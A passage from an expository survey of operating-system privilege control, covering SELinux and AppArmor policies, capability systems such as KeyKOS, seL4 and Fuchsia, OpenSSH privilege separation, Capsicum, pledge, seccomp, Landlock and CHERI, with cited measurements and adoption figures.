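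Paths are easier to read than labels and don't require labeling the disk first. But distributions keep files in different places, so a profile written for one may need changes to work on another, as *The RAppArmor Package* (2013) notes about its own profiles for statistical software.

The two systems also differ when a file moves or gains a second name. If Alice moves a page from her home directory to the website's directory, AppArmor applies the rule for the new location and the web server can read it. Under SELinux the page may keep its old type, and the server gets an error. But if a secret file gains a second name inside the website's directory, AppArmor lets the server read it by that name. The SELinux label belongs to the file itself, so it still protects the secret.

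A profile that has to suit many programs will be loose. According to *Lic-Sec* (2020), Docker's default AppArmor profile stops containers from attaching disks but doesn't restrict their use of the network or Linux capabilities. Administrators can write stricter profiles, but this takes considerable skill.

### The size of a policy

*CASPR* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the standard SELinux policy of CentOS 7, a distribution for servers. The policy had 107,834 rules, covering 823 domains and 4,279 types of object. Many rules apply to whole groups of types, and expanding these gives 173.5 million separate permissions. That figure counts opening, reading and locking the same type of file as three permissions, so it exaggerates how much an administrator has to understand. The number of rules isn't a reliable guide either, since CentOS 6 had about three times as many distinct rules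 as CentOS 7 but granted about a quarter fewer permissions.

Few administrators write a policy like this themselves. Loscocco and Smalley expected that people without security expertise would need ready-made policies, and distributions now supply and share them. In February 2025, openSUSE's Tumbleweed distribution switched from AppArmor to SELinux, for new installations only (openSUSE, *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default*, 2025). Its developers started from Fedora's policy and, according to It's FOSS's *openSUSE Tumbleweed Ditches AppArmor for SELinux*, made some changes of their own.

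Administrators still have to fit a ready-made policy to their own machines. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026), which describes a competitor to SELinux, cites a guideline on secure web servers from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. According to the guideline, using SELinux took a lot of work because administrators had to study both their applications and the standard policy. TOMOYO's developers had an interest in quoting this, but a usability study by Schreuders and colleagues, summarised in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024), also found many problems in both SELinux and AppArmor.

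### Making rules from refusals

When the kernel refuses a legitimate request, the tool audit2allow can turn the log entry into a new rule that allows it. Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* warns administrators not to try this first. In one of its examples, two web pages still have the type user_home_t, probably because someone moved them from a home directory. The right fix is to reset their labels. A rule made from the log would let the web server read every file with that type, including a user's diary. The website would work again, so the administrator might never notice the mistake.

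Administrators make mistakes of this kind under other access systems too. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) found that many had granted too much access after trial and error. They studied 486 posts, mainly from question-and-answer sites, according to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025). People who post there are already having trouble, so the study doesn't measure how common the errors are among administrators generally. Xu and colleagues attributed much of the problem to error messages that don't include the reason a request was refused.

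SELinux policies also come with switches for common needs. ManKier's *httpd_selinux* lists many for the web server, including separate ones for connecting to databases and to the network in general, both off by default. A switch is safer than a rule made from a log because a policy developer has already decided what it should cover, but an administrator has to know that it exists.

### How many people switch it off?

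The best counts of SELinux use are old and come from Fedora, which once collected reports from machines whose owners agreed to send them. *SElinux on upgraded machines* (Anderson, 2008) quoted the figures for about 175,000 machines in December 2008. SELinux was enabled on 85.5% of them and enforcing its rules on 75.7%.

An earlier count had found SELinux enabled on only 46.7% of machines. Morris questioned that figure in *SELinux smolt stats* and asked for the share among machines running Fedora 8, which had reported their SELinux status all along. That share was 94%. He added that it was unclear what any of these numbers meant. They came from volunteers' machines, not a sample of company servers.

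Later evidence is anecdotal. In *selinux on/off percentage*, Peltier (2012) reported that he enforced SELinux on almost all his servers but left it off on desktops, because he found it very difficult to manage in a research environment. The one or two servers where he didn't enforce it ran old code that would have taken months to figure out. In *Why it's time to stop setting SELinux to Permissive or Disabled*, Wallen (2021) complained that too many administrators still switched it off, but gave no count.

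### Services first, users later

Linux distributions made a division similar to Peltier's between servers and desktops. In 2004 Fedora tried a strict policy that covered the programs people ran themselves as well as services. It caused so much trouble that the next release used a "targeted" policy, which confined selected services and put ordinary user sessions in a domain called unconfined_t, where they had very few limits.

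A policy for a web server is relatively easy to write because the server does much the same things every day, and it is likely to be useful because anyone on the network can try to attack the server. It is much harder to predict what people will do with desktop programs. A policy that let a text editor open every file its user might want to edit would have to include nearly all the user's files.

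Fedora later began removing a few risky memory permissions from the unconfined domain. It also developed a separate server-only policy to meet a government certification standard. But under the targeted policy, an administrator's root shell normally stays unconfined. SELinux can restrict root, but in its usual configuration it restricts the root processes of selected services much more tightly than it restricts a person logged in as root.

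### Attacks stopped and missed

A Red Hat guide lists attacks that the default policy restricted. One used a flaw in OpenPegasus, a server management program, that could have given root to an attacker on the network. The default policy in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 limited what the attacker could do. Red Hat has reason to collect successes, and we can't tell from its list how often the policy failed. Still, type enforcement should work well in cases like this, because the attacker starts inside a confined service.

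SELinux helps much less against an attacker who already has an account. Attackers could exploit the pkexec flaw on Fedora and CentOS even though both come with SELinux switched on. Xiao and colleagues describe another failure, involving a 2019 kernel flaw in the feature that lets one process inspect and control another. SELinux has a switch that blocks this feature, but it was off on the vulnerable systems. Turning it on stops programmers from using debuggers, which need the feature.

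The code that enforces a policy can also have bugs. The University of Toronto's *Vulnerability advisory CrackArmor* (2026) describes nine flaws that had been in AppArmor, a kernel module meant to limit root, since 2017. Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* lists their possible effects, which range from crashing the machine to giving an ordinary user root.

### Generated policies

Xiao and colleagues' CASPR recommends SELinux rules by comparing similar programs. It groups domains that already share permissions, and also uses file locations, accesses that occur together in the logs, and the policy's existing groups of types. If most domains in a group may read a certain directory, CASPR treats that permission as a candidate for the others. It compares object types in a similar way, and recommends a rule only if both comparisons support it.

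The researchers hid 10% of the existing rules and tested whether CASPR could recover them. Its accuracy averaged 91.6% across six systems, but it also recommended 13.7% of the permissions that the real policies refused. On CentOS 7, accuracy fell to 82.4% for new types with no rules yet, which is where administrators most need help. The test also treated the existing policy as correct, so reproducing one of its unnecessary permissions counted as a success.

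In *Automatic generation of AppArmor security policies based on large language models*, Sha, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed a program's code, ran the program extensively to collect logs, and gave both to a language model to write the profile. They found the profiles comprehensive and succinct, and the programs still ran normally. Checking that a program runs normally would reveal a missing permission but not an unnecessary one.

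An access policy can compile and still be wrong. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports tests on policies for online services, which are written in different languages from SELinux's. A model asked directly for rules that forbid something got 62.5% of them wrong. The faulty answers compiled, but many had no active rule against the forbidden action. SELinux denies access by default, so this omission would do less harm there. An overly broad "allow" rule would be more dangerous and would also compile.

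*Reparo* (2026) used models to generate policies for 228 code repositories and let them try to repair any that a validator rejected. After repair, 92.2% of the policies from Gemma-4-12B, a small model, were valid in one language, but only 39.7% were valid in another. Larger models did better, and one had only eight invalid statements left in the first language, all from a single repository. Validity shows only that a policy is well formed, so *Reparo* also compared the policies' decisions with the expected answers to test requests.

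Another approach is to check a policy, whoever wrote it, with formal logic. *Automated SELinux RBAC Policy Verification Using SMT* (2023) addresses the risk that a policy permits something its administrator did not intend. HEP Journals' *Policy as Code* (2026) promotes a similar method on the grounds that nobody can audit tens of thousands of rules by hand. A person must still state what the policy should permit or forbid.

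### Is the complexity new?

SELinux's defenders reply that access control on Unix was already complex. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange in *fedora-selinux-list Digest, Vol 7, Issue 1*, one participant thought it would take several years to make SELinux manageable for ordinary administrators. Russell Coker, who packaged SELinux for other users, agreed that more work was needed, but pointed out that people had relied on Unix permissions for many years without comparable tools for analysing them. He wanted a tool that could trace how users gain access through setuid programs, as existing tools could do for an SELinux policy.

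Coker makes a good point. The six rules for insmod describe what happens on any Linux machine when an administrator loads a module. Without SELinux, nobody has to write these rules down, but there is also no way to check them.

A written policy describes what a program does, so it has to be updated when the program changes, often by people who don't maintain the program itself. Red Hat gives the example of a new version of the PostgreSQL database that does something the current policy doesn't cover, so the kernel refuses the request even though the program is working correctly. Some Fedora users have called the rules an unmaintainable duplicate of what programs already do. Others replied that new faults kept appearing because each release applied policies to more programs. Both can be true, since each added program means another policy to keep up to date.

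## What have systems built on capabilities from the start achieved?

Systems built on object capabilities avoid much of the work of writing a policy for each program, because programs receive permissions while they run. An object capability is an unforgeable reference to one object, such as a file, and it specifies what the holder may do with that object. Programs in these systems have no other way to refer to anything outside their own memory, so a program without a capability for Alice's diary can't even ask the kernel to open it.

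### Holding and passing a reference

The idea of capabilities comes from MIT, where Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1965) described a hypothetical supervisor, or kernel, for computers that many people would share. The 1966 journal version introduced the word "capability", according to *Early Capability Architectures*.

The supervisor keeps a numbered list of capabilities for each running computation. Programs can do the following with them:

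| Operation | How it works |
|---|---|
| Hold | The supervisor stores the list, and the program knows only the numbers, so it can't forge an entry |
| Use | The program gives an entry's number, and the system checks that the entry allows the operation |
| Pass on | A program can copy an entry into the list of another program that it controls |
| Weaken | The copy may allow less than the original, such as reading without writing, but never more |
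| Lose | A program can give up an entry, a controlling program can remove it, or the owner can delete the object itself |

Suppose Alice starts a spelling checker and gives it read-only capabilities for her diary and a dictionary. The checker can refer to the diary as entry 1 and the dictionary as entry 2. The system refuses if the checker tries to write to entry 1, and finds nothing there if the checker tries to use entry 3.

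Dennis and Van Horn did not apply this strictly. When the supervisor started a computation for Alice, it supplied a capability for her top directory, with an owner's powers, so the program could reach everything she owned, as on Unix. To restrict a program, another program had to start it in a subordinate environment with only selected capabilities. Dennis and Van Horn suggested doing this when debugging programs likely to misbehave.

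They also proposed an equivalent of setuid programs. A caller could enter a service only at approved points, and the service then ran with its own list of capabilities plus one that the caller chose to pass. Unlike the passwd program, a password service built this way would hold a capability for the password file and nothing else of importance.

### The billing file

An accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, convinced one of its engineers that capabilities were necessary. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told the story in 1988, about eleven years after it happened:

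1. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted it to record which language features people used, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory. It wrote the statistics to a file called STAT.
2. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
3. One user gave the name of BILL, a file in SYSX that held the company's billing information.
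4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The system saw that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler had permission to write to BILL, but the user did not. The compiler's request contained only a file name and did not specify whose permissions to use. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it was acting for two parties and could not keep their permissions separate.

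A more precise access list could have kept the compiler out of BILL. But the compiler had to write to STAT, so a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the output file. Hardy considered having the compiler reject names in SYSX, but some users might have had good reason to put their output there. Rejecting BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

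With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name:

| Step | With file names and an access list | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses where the output goes | Types "BILL" | Must pass a capability, and has none for BILL |
| The compiler writes the debugging output | Opens the named file, using any permission it has | Uses the capability the user passed |
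| The compiler writes the statistics | Opens STAT by name | Uses its own capability for STAT |

Ritchie's attack on the Unix mail program had the same form: the attacker controlled the file name, and the program supplied root's permission.

A programmer can still recreate the problem by writing a compiler that accepts a file name and looks it up with its own directory capability. Miller and colleagues write in *Capability Myths Demolished* that "no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs". Capabilities make the safe version easier to write, because the reference that identifies the file also carries the permission to use it.

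### Taking access back

On a system with access lists, Alice can shut Bob out of a file by deleting his entry. On a capability system, Bob holds a capability and may have passed a copy to Ted, so critics concluded that revoking access was infeasible.

Miller and colleagues answered with a method that David Redell had described in 1974. Alice creates a small program called a forwarder, which holds her capability for the file and passes on any request it receives. She gives Bob a capability for the forwarder rather than for the file. To end his access, she makes the forwarder drop its reference to the file. Bob keeps his capability but can no longer use it to reach the file. Ted loses access too, because Bob could only give him access to the same forwarder.

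Alice has to plan for this before she shares the file. A forwarder also adds a step to every request, although some systems cache the destination of a chain of forwarders and skip the intermediate steps. To find out who can reach a file, an administrator has to trace references through many programs, whereas an access list is in one place.

### Preventing leaks

A second objection concerned confinement, which means preventing a program from giving away the information or access it has. In 1984 W. E. Boebert described a system with a secret level and a public level. Programs at the secret level may read public files but must not write to them, since that could leak secrets. A public program stores its capability for writing to a public file inside that file. A secret program then reads the file, obtains the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the file.

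The attack works if programs can store a capability wherever they can store data. Miller and colleagues replied that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission to read a file's data doesn't include permission to take capabilities from it. Boebert's result does apply to systems such as Amoeba, where a capability is a string of bits, like a password. In systems that keep them separate, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a reference to. Someone who wants to confine a group of programs can therefore start them with no references that lead outside the group.

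Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. In 2015 Jerry Leichter complained on a cryptography mailing list that Miller and colleagues had cheated a bit by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. His complaint seems unfair on revocation, since a forwarder is an ordinary program and needs no change to the model. Miller and Shapiro argued in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs against capabilities covered only the arrangement of permissions and left out what programs such as forwarders do with them.

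### KeyKOS and EROS

Hardy and his colleagues built KeyKOS, a capability system for IBM mainframes, first at Tymshare and then at Key Logic. It had directories and other familiar features, but programs reached all of them through capabilities.

KeyKOS confined programs with "factories", which created new copies of a program from approved parts. A customer could check that a copy had no way to send data elsewhere before giving it anything confidential. The program's owner could charge customers to use it without letting them read its code. Hardy wrote that his company's systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He was selling KeyKOS at the time and gave no measurements.

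In the 1990s Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, rebuilt much of the KeyKOS design for ordinary PC processors as EROS. He and Samuel Weber later published a formal proof about EROS's confinement mechanism. KeyKOS and EROS showed that a complete system could run on capabilities, but neither attracted enough software to compete with Unix or Windows. KeyKOS is no longer on sale, and work on EROS has ended.

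### seL4

seL4 is the most thoroughly checked capability system. It is a microkernel, which means that only a minimal core runs in the processor's privileged mode, while file systems, network software and device drivers run as separate programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000–12,000 lines. The Linux kernel has about 20 million.

Every system call in seL4 uses a capability. A program can derive a weaker capability from its own, give it to another program and later revoke it, without needing an intermediary to forward requests. Heiser (2020) points out in *The seL4 Microkernel* that Linux capabilities, unlike seL4's, leave programs open to the confused deputy problem Hardy described.

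In 2009 the developers finished a computer-checked proof that the kernel's C code does only what its formal specification allows. This rules out common faults such as writing past the end of an array. Later proofs showed that, under this specification, a program on a correctly configured system can't read or change another program's data without permission, or stop the other program from using its own resources. A separate tool checks that the compiler translated the C code correctly.

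| Part of the work | Amount |
|---|---|
| C code in 2009 | 8,700 lines, of which the proof covered 7,500 |
| Proof in 2009 | 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code it covered |
| Work on that proof alone | 11 person-years |
| All work on the kernel, including design, code, new research and tools | About 25 person-years |
| Proofs in 2026 | Well over a million lines |

The 2009 code and proof sizes and the 25 person-years are from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. The other figures are from Heiser, a member of the group. He writes that the effort of proving a kernel correct grows with the square of its specification's size, so a specification twice as long would take about four times the work. AI-written proofs may change this, but the figures help explain why the developers left so much out of the kernel.

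The proofs assume that the hardware works as documented and that the specification matches its authors' intent. They cover only one processor core and don't rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns something from how long an operation takes. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, they also omit the code that starts the kernel and the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach. Coverage varies by processor. For 64-bit Intel and AMD machines, the Foundation lists a proof that the code matches the specification, but no proofs of the security properties.

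Some of these gaps contained flaws. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* described a bug in the handling of the processor's cache, which the proofs had assumed to be correct. The bug let a program with enough authority crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors, including in verified configurations. A more serious bug let attackers run code inside the kernel, but only in an unverified configuration for virtual machines. For the next release, the developers audited code that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems and announces that the proofs of the security properties are now complete for 64-bit Arm.

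Microkernels have a reputation for being slow because a program that wants to read a file must exchange messages with other programs. Heiser cites a 2019 comparison in which sending a message on seL4 took only 10–20% longer than the minimum the hardware allowed. Another microkernel, Fiasco.OC, took more than twice as long as seL4, and Zircon, the kernel of Google's Fuchsia, took almost nine times as long. The comparison measured only the messages, so we can't infer the speed of a complete system from it.

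For a complete system, developers still have to supply everything the kernel omits. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes", and says most successful projects either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. In a US military research programme, engineers moved the software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter onto seL4 in stages:

1. They put the existing Linux system, unchanged, into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security.
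2. They moved the camera software, which they trusted least, to a second virtual machine and made the network software a separate program.
3. They divided the other important parts into separate programs and left only the camera software on Linux.

Professional attackers had easily broken into the original system. In the final version they could take over the Linux part but could not get from there to the rest of the helicopter. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from capabilities and how much from dividing the software, but the division depended on seL4 to enforce it.

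The car maker NIO has used seL4 in its electric cars since 2024, and seL4 also runs in aircraft and military systems. LionsOS, a newer system built on seL4, makes development easier by setting the programs and their connections in advance. One of its network drivers, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775.

### Fuchsia

Google's Fuchsia was a rare attempt by a large company to bring a new capability system to consumers. Its programs hold "handles", each of which refers to one kernel object and carries specific rights. A program can pass a handle to another program or make a copy with fewer rights. When Fuchsia starts a program, it supplies the files and services that the program's description lists as needed and the system's designers have agreed to provide.

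In 2021, Google replaced the Linux-based system on its first Nest Hub, a small home display, with Fuchsia. It later did the same on the Nest Hub Max and the second-generation Nest Hub. Owners received Fuchsia as an update, and the screen looked much the same afterwards. These three displays still appear to be the only consumer products that use Fuchsia as their main system. By 2024, Google engineers were also working on a small version that could run in a virtual machine on Android.

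Google wrote a layer called Starnix to run existing Linux programs on Fuchsia. It accepts Linux system calls and carries them out using Fuchsia's own services. Programs in Starnix can have Linux user IDs, including 0 (root), but a program that becomes root gains no handles for the rest of the machine. It may still gain power over the other Linux programs in the same environment.

### HongMeng

Huawei gave up some of the usual protections in its HongMeng kernel so that it could run Linux software and drivers at competitive speed. In a strict capability system, a service that needs information about an object in the kernel has to ask the kernel each time. HongMeng's designers found that this slowed the system down, so they had the kernel let the service directly read the memory page containing the object.

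HongMeng also runs some trusted services in the processor's privileged mode and combines others that exchange many messages. This means fewer slow crossings between protected areas, but a fault in one of these services can do more damage. These choices can differ between products, so a phone may have weaker internal barriers than a car.

In 2024 HongMeng's designers reported that it was running on tens of millions of devices, including routers, cars and phones, and that it was usually faster than Linux. Huawei has since made it the kernel of HarmonyOS NEXT, the version of its phone system that no longer runs Android apps, and brought that system to laptops in 2025. HongMeng has reached far more people than Fuchsia, but it is weaker evidence for object capabilities because its designers replaced part of that model.

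### Where root's power went

None of these systems needs an account that can override every check. But when a machine starts, some program has to receive the authority that all the others will use. On seL4, the kernel gives the first program capabilities for all the free memory. That program can divide the machine into parts and give each to a separate manager. Fuchsia's first program receives a handle for a "root job" that contains every other process, and another handle that controls the hardware. Google later split the hardware handle into narrower ones, much as Linux divided root.

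Unlike root, the first program can give its power away. On a seL4 system with a fixed design, it creates the other programs, distributes the capabilities and doesn't have to keep any. KeyKOS and EROS rarely had to distribute capabilities again, because they regularly saved the whole running system to disk, including every program's capabilities, and resumed from that copy after a power failure.

If no running program can add another, someone has to install software from outside. For a fixed seL4 system, that means rebuilding the whole system, so whoever controls the build decides what every program may do. On Google's displays and Huawei's phones, the maker controls the updates. An attacker who takes over one program on such a device may gain very little, but one who can issue a false update could take full control of every device that accepts it.

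Repairs on a capability system also need planning, because somebody must already hold a capability for the broken part. On Linux, an administrator with root can inspect any part of a broken machine, including parts that nobody expected to fail. The first program that seL4 starts can keep the power to revoke everything it gave to one part of the system and restart that part. It can do this without the power to read that part's data, because the kernel clears memory before reusing it. An engineer who wants to find out why the part failed may therefore need a debugging capability that the designers provided in advance, and an attacker could benefit from stealing that capability.

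### Why one maker helps

Google could replace the operating system on its displays because it controlled nearly all the software they ran. NIO likewise decides which programs its cars contain and which of them need to communicate. Someone still has to work out what each program needs, as with SELinux, but the carmaker's engineers can do this once for each software version.

On a personal computer, people install programs that the maker has never seen. Capabilities are in principle well suited to this. Whoever writes a policy has to predict which files Alice will open in her text editor, but a capability system can let her choose a file and then pass the editor a capability for that file alone. But existing editors open files by name, so someone has to rewrite them or run them in a compatibility layer that gives them access to many files at once.

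Device drivers are a similar obstacle. Writing a short driver for one network chip is manageable when the maker has chosen the chip, but a general PC system needs drivers for thousands of devices. LionsOS can run Linux drivers in virtual machines, but they run more slowly and bring in all the Linux code they depend on. Sculpt OS, which can run on seL4, is an attempt at a general-purpose system, so one maker doesn't strictly need to control both the hardware and the programs. But a maker that supplies both can avoid most of the compatibility work.

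Adding capabilities to an existing system would preserve its programs and drivers. Hardy advised against it because, in systems that had tried it, the combined disadvantages sometimes outweighed the advantages. Later, Capsicum added capabilities to Unix, and CHERI added them to the processor.

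## How much existing code must change to run with less privilege?

A program's developers can reduce its privileges by dividing it into parts or by making it give up powers it no longer needs. They know the program better than an outsider who writes an access policy for it, and they can update the limits whenever they update the code. But they have to restrict each program separately, and some programs are much easier to restrict than others.

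### OpenSSH's monitor

OpenSSH is the usual program for logging in to a Unix machine over a network. Its server needs root privileges throughout a connection because it has to check passwords, prove the machine's identity with a secret key and create terminals for users. It also processes data from strangers, so a bug in the code that handles this data could give one of them root access.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, described how they split the server into two processes. A small monitor keeps root's power. A child process handles the network traffic under an otherwise unused user number, and sees an empty directory in place of the file system. A login by Alice works like this:

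1. The child and Alice's computer agree on encryption keys. The child sends the monitor a short digest of the exchange, and the monitor signs it without revealing the secret key.
2. The child passes Alice's name and password to the monitor, which checks them and remembers the result.
3. The child now has to become Alice, but only root can change a process's user number. So the child hands its data to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new child that has Alice's user number and the old child's data.
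4. The monitor opens a terminal for Alice and passes its file descriptor to the new child.

The monitor accepts only requests that belong to the current stage, and shuts down if it receives any other.

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. The messiest part was passing the compression library's state to a new process, because the library keeps a running history of the data and can't continue without it. Afterwards, about two thirds of the server's code, including its libraries, ran without root. Logging in took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference smaller than the measurement error.

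Privilege separation in OpenSSH would have contained five flaws found in earlier versions, each of which could have given an attacker root. Two of them came to light only after the new design was written. One was in the compression library, so nobody could have found it by reading OpenSSH's own code. These five are examples, not a complete count. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged child process can still connect to other machines on the network or look for a flaw in the kernel. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

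### Capsicum

*A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (2017) attributes part of this success to the goal of keeping root's power away from exposed code. Unix programs can do this by changing a process's user number. The method works much less well for programs like gzip, which compresses files. Gzip never has root, but a malicious file that takes it over gets Alice's ambient authority. Alice can't run gzip under another user number, because switching user numbers requires root.

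*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a way for programs on FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, to give up this authority without root's help. It builds on file descriptors, which already resemble object capabilities because a program can't forge one but can pass one to another program. But an ordinary descriptor allows too much. For example, a program that opened a file only for reading may still be able to change the file's permission bits through the descriptor. Capsicum lets the program limit a descriptor to a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60.

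The program then makes a system call that puts it into "capability mode". From then on, the kernel refuses any request that refers to something by a system-wide name, such as a file path, a process number or a network address. The program can still use whatever it has open, and can open files inside a directory if it holds a descriptor for that directory. It can't leave capability mode, and neither can any process it starts.

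Watson and colleagues converted four programs:

| Program | Purpose | Lines added or changed | Existing structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | Displays network traffic | 2, or about 10 with tighter limits on the terminal | Opens what it needs, then only reads and prints |
| dhclient | Gets a network address for the machine | 2 | Its developers had already separated the privileged part |
| Chromium | Web browser | About 100 | Already displayed pages in separate processes |
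| gzip | Compresses files | 409, or about 16% of its source code | A single process, which they had to divide |

The number of changes needed depended much more on a program's structure than on its size. Gzip, with only a few thousand lines of code, needed four times as many changes as Chromium, which has more than four million lines.

The slowdown was small. Reading a single byte through a restricted descriptor took 9% longer, and gzip took 2.4 milliseconds longer per run, regardless of file size.

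Chromium also allows a comparison between systems, because its developers had built a different sandbox for each:

| System and method | Lines of code | What the sandbox still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, access control lists | 22,350 | Network connections, and files on many USB sticks |
| Linux, an early form of seccomp | 11,301 | Reading any file that the user could read |
| Linux, a setuid helper that hides the file system | 605 | Network connections |
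| macOS, rules based on file paths | 560 | Some shared memory, which the rules could only allow or forbid as a whole |
| Linux, SELinux | 200 | Reading all the system's configuration files, and interference between sandboxes |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | Whatever the browser had passed in |

Capsicum's designers made this comparison themselves, and their 100 lines relied on the way Chromium's developers had already divided the program for other systems. The table is still good evidence that a poorly suited mechanism can take thousands of extra lines of code and leave large gaps.

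Few other developers adopted Capsicum. The 2023 survey in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* found it in 43 of about 30,800 FreeBSD packages. Capsicum also doesn't protect a program's Linux users, who usually outnumber its FreeBSD users.

### pledge and unveil

OpenBSD, another free version of Unix, has two simpler system calls. With pledge, a program declares which kinds of operation it will use from then on. With unveil, it lists the files and directories it needs, and the kernel hides the rest. A spelling checker for Alice's diary might contain these lines:

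```
unveil("/usr/share/dict", "r");
unveil("/home/alice/diary.txt", "r");
pledge("stdio rpath", NULL);
/* open the dictionary and the diary */
pledge("stdio", NULL);
/* check the spelling and print the mistakes */
```

The first two lines leave only the dictionary directory and the diary visible, and "r" makes them read-only. The third limits the program to basic input and output ("stdio") and opening files for reading ("rpath"). It leaves out a promise called "unveil", so the program can't make any more files visible. Once both files are open, the last call gives up "rpath". If an attacker then makes the checker try to open Alice's email, the kernel kills the checker.

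Each call blocks some access that the other allows. According to OpenBSD slides from 2018, the Chrome browser, when restricted only by pledge, could still read a user's SSH keys, the secret files used for remote logins.

A pledged program's restrictions don't automatically apply to programs it starts, but it can set limits for them in advance. According to OpenBSD's *pledge* manual page, if it doesn't, the new program runs without any and "hopefully makes a new pledge soon". This is convenient for a server that has to run other people's scripts, but it weakens the sandbox of any program that keeps permission to start others.

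In the 2023 survey, 33 of the 36 processes running after a fresh installation of OpenBSD used pledge or unveil. On Debian, only 5 of 120 processes used seccomp, the Linux equivalent, and on FreeBSD only 3 of 47 used Capsicum. But only 1.5% of OpenBSD's optional packages called pledge or unveil directly. OpenBSD's developers write or maintain the base system and can change all of it, while most packages come from people who also support other systems.

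In *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils*, Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari (2026) tracked both calls through 19 releases and found that their use grew steadily. They concluded that such restrictions need not be as hard to adopt as researchers have often suggested. That seems right for a project whose developers control both the kernel and the programs, but the low figure for packages suggests that other projects find adoption harder or less worthwhile.

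### seccomp and Landlock

Linux divides the same job between two mechanisms. One is seccomp, in which a program gives the kernel a filter, and the kernel runs it on each of the program's later system calls. The filter can check the call's number and any arguments that are plain numbers. It can't check a file name, because the kernel receives only the memory address where the name is stored, and the program could change the name after the check. So seccomp can stop a program from opening files, but can't limit it to one particular file.

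Landlock lets a program restrict itself to certain directories, with separate rights for reading, writing and executing. The program doesn't need root, but it must first set the no_new_privs flag, which stops it from gaining privileges by running setuid programs.

Seccomp filters can be very precise. The one for arping, a network testing tool, allows only nine system calls, while pledge's "stdio" promise alone allows 69 on OpenBSD. But precision takes more code. The developer of gmid, a small network server, wrote 549 lines for seccomp, 96 for pledge and unveil, and 28 for Capsicum. The developer of xwallpaper, which sets the desktop background, copied OpenBSD's list of 69 calls into a seccomp filter.

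Seccomp dates from 2005. Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSH and several container tools use it, and these programs are obvious targets for attack and have experienced developers. It is rare elsewhere. The survey found it in 406 of Debian's nearly 60,000 packages, and 97 of those were versions of Firefox. About 17% of Debian packages depended on a package that used it, but some may use that package only for a minor task.

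Landlock has been part of Linux only since version 5.13, released in 2021, and no package in the survey used it for a real sandbox. Landlock's *Integrations* page now lists several dozen projects, including Arch Linux's package manager, the XZ compression tools and the Suricata network monitor. Many of the rest are tools for confining other programs, including AI agents. Landlock suits these tools because it doesn't require root. The page doesn't show how well each project uses Landlock, and it lists the proposals for systemd and for runc, a program that starts containers, as still open.

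Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and Red Hat all enable Landlock, so availability no longer explains its slow start. Missing features probably explain more of it. At a conference in October 2026, Salaün and Noack (2026) were still presenting controls for local sockets, signals between processes and one of the main types of network traffic. In *Sandboxing services with Landlock*, Salaün (2025) also acknowledged that administrators had no well-integrated way to apply it to system services. His newer tool, presented in *Island* (Salaün, 2026), runs existing programs unchanged under Landlock. This saves the programs' developers work, but somebody else then has to decide what access each program needs.

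### CHERI

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, puts capabilities into the processor. It changes pointers, the values a program uses to refer to places in memory. An ordinary pointer is just an address, and a faulty C program can use one to reach data unrelated to its task. The 2021 flaw in sudo, for example, let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory.

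Besides an address, a CHERI pointer contains the limits of the block it refers to and the operations it permits. The processor stops any access outside those limits. A program can narrow a pointer's limits but never widen them. A hidden bit marks the pointer as valid, and the processor clears that bit if the program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, so an attacker can't forge a valid pointer.

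Developers have to recompile their programs for CHERI but usually change little of the code. For *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021) adapted a desktop system of about six million lines in three staff-months. They changed 0.026% of the lines, although they did little testing of the running programs. Companies, universities and government bodies have since adapted over 100 million lines, according to an estimate in CTSRD-CHERI's *Software ecosystem enablement*.

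Software that handles memory in unusual ways takes more work:

- *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* (2026) reports that adapting the Ruby programming language took 464 lines, or 0.077%. This left out the part that translates Ruby into machine code as it runs and the part that connects it to other languages. About 14% of the tests in the largest set still didn't pass.
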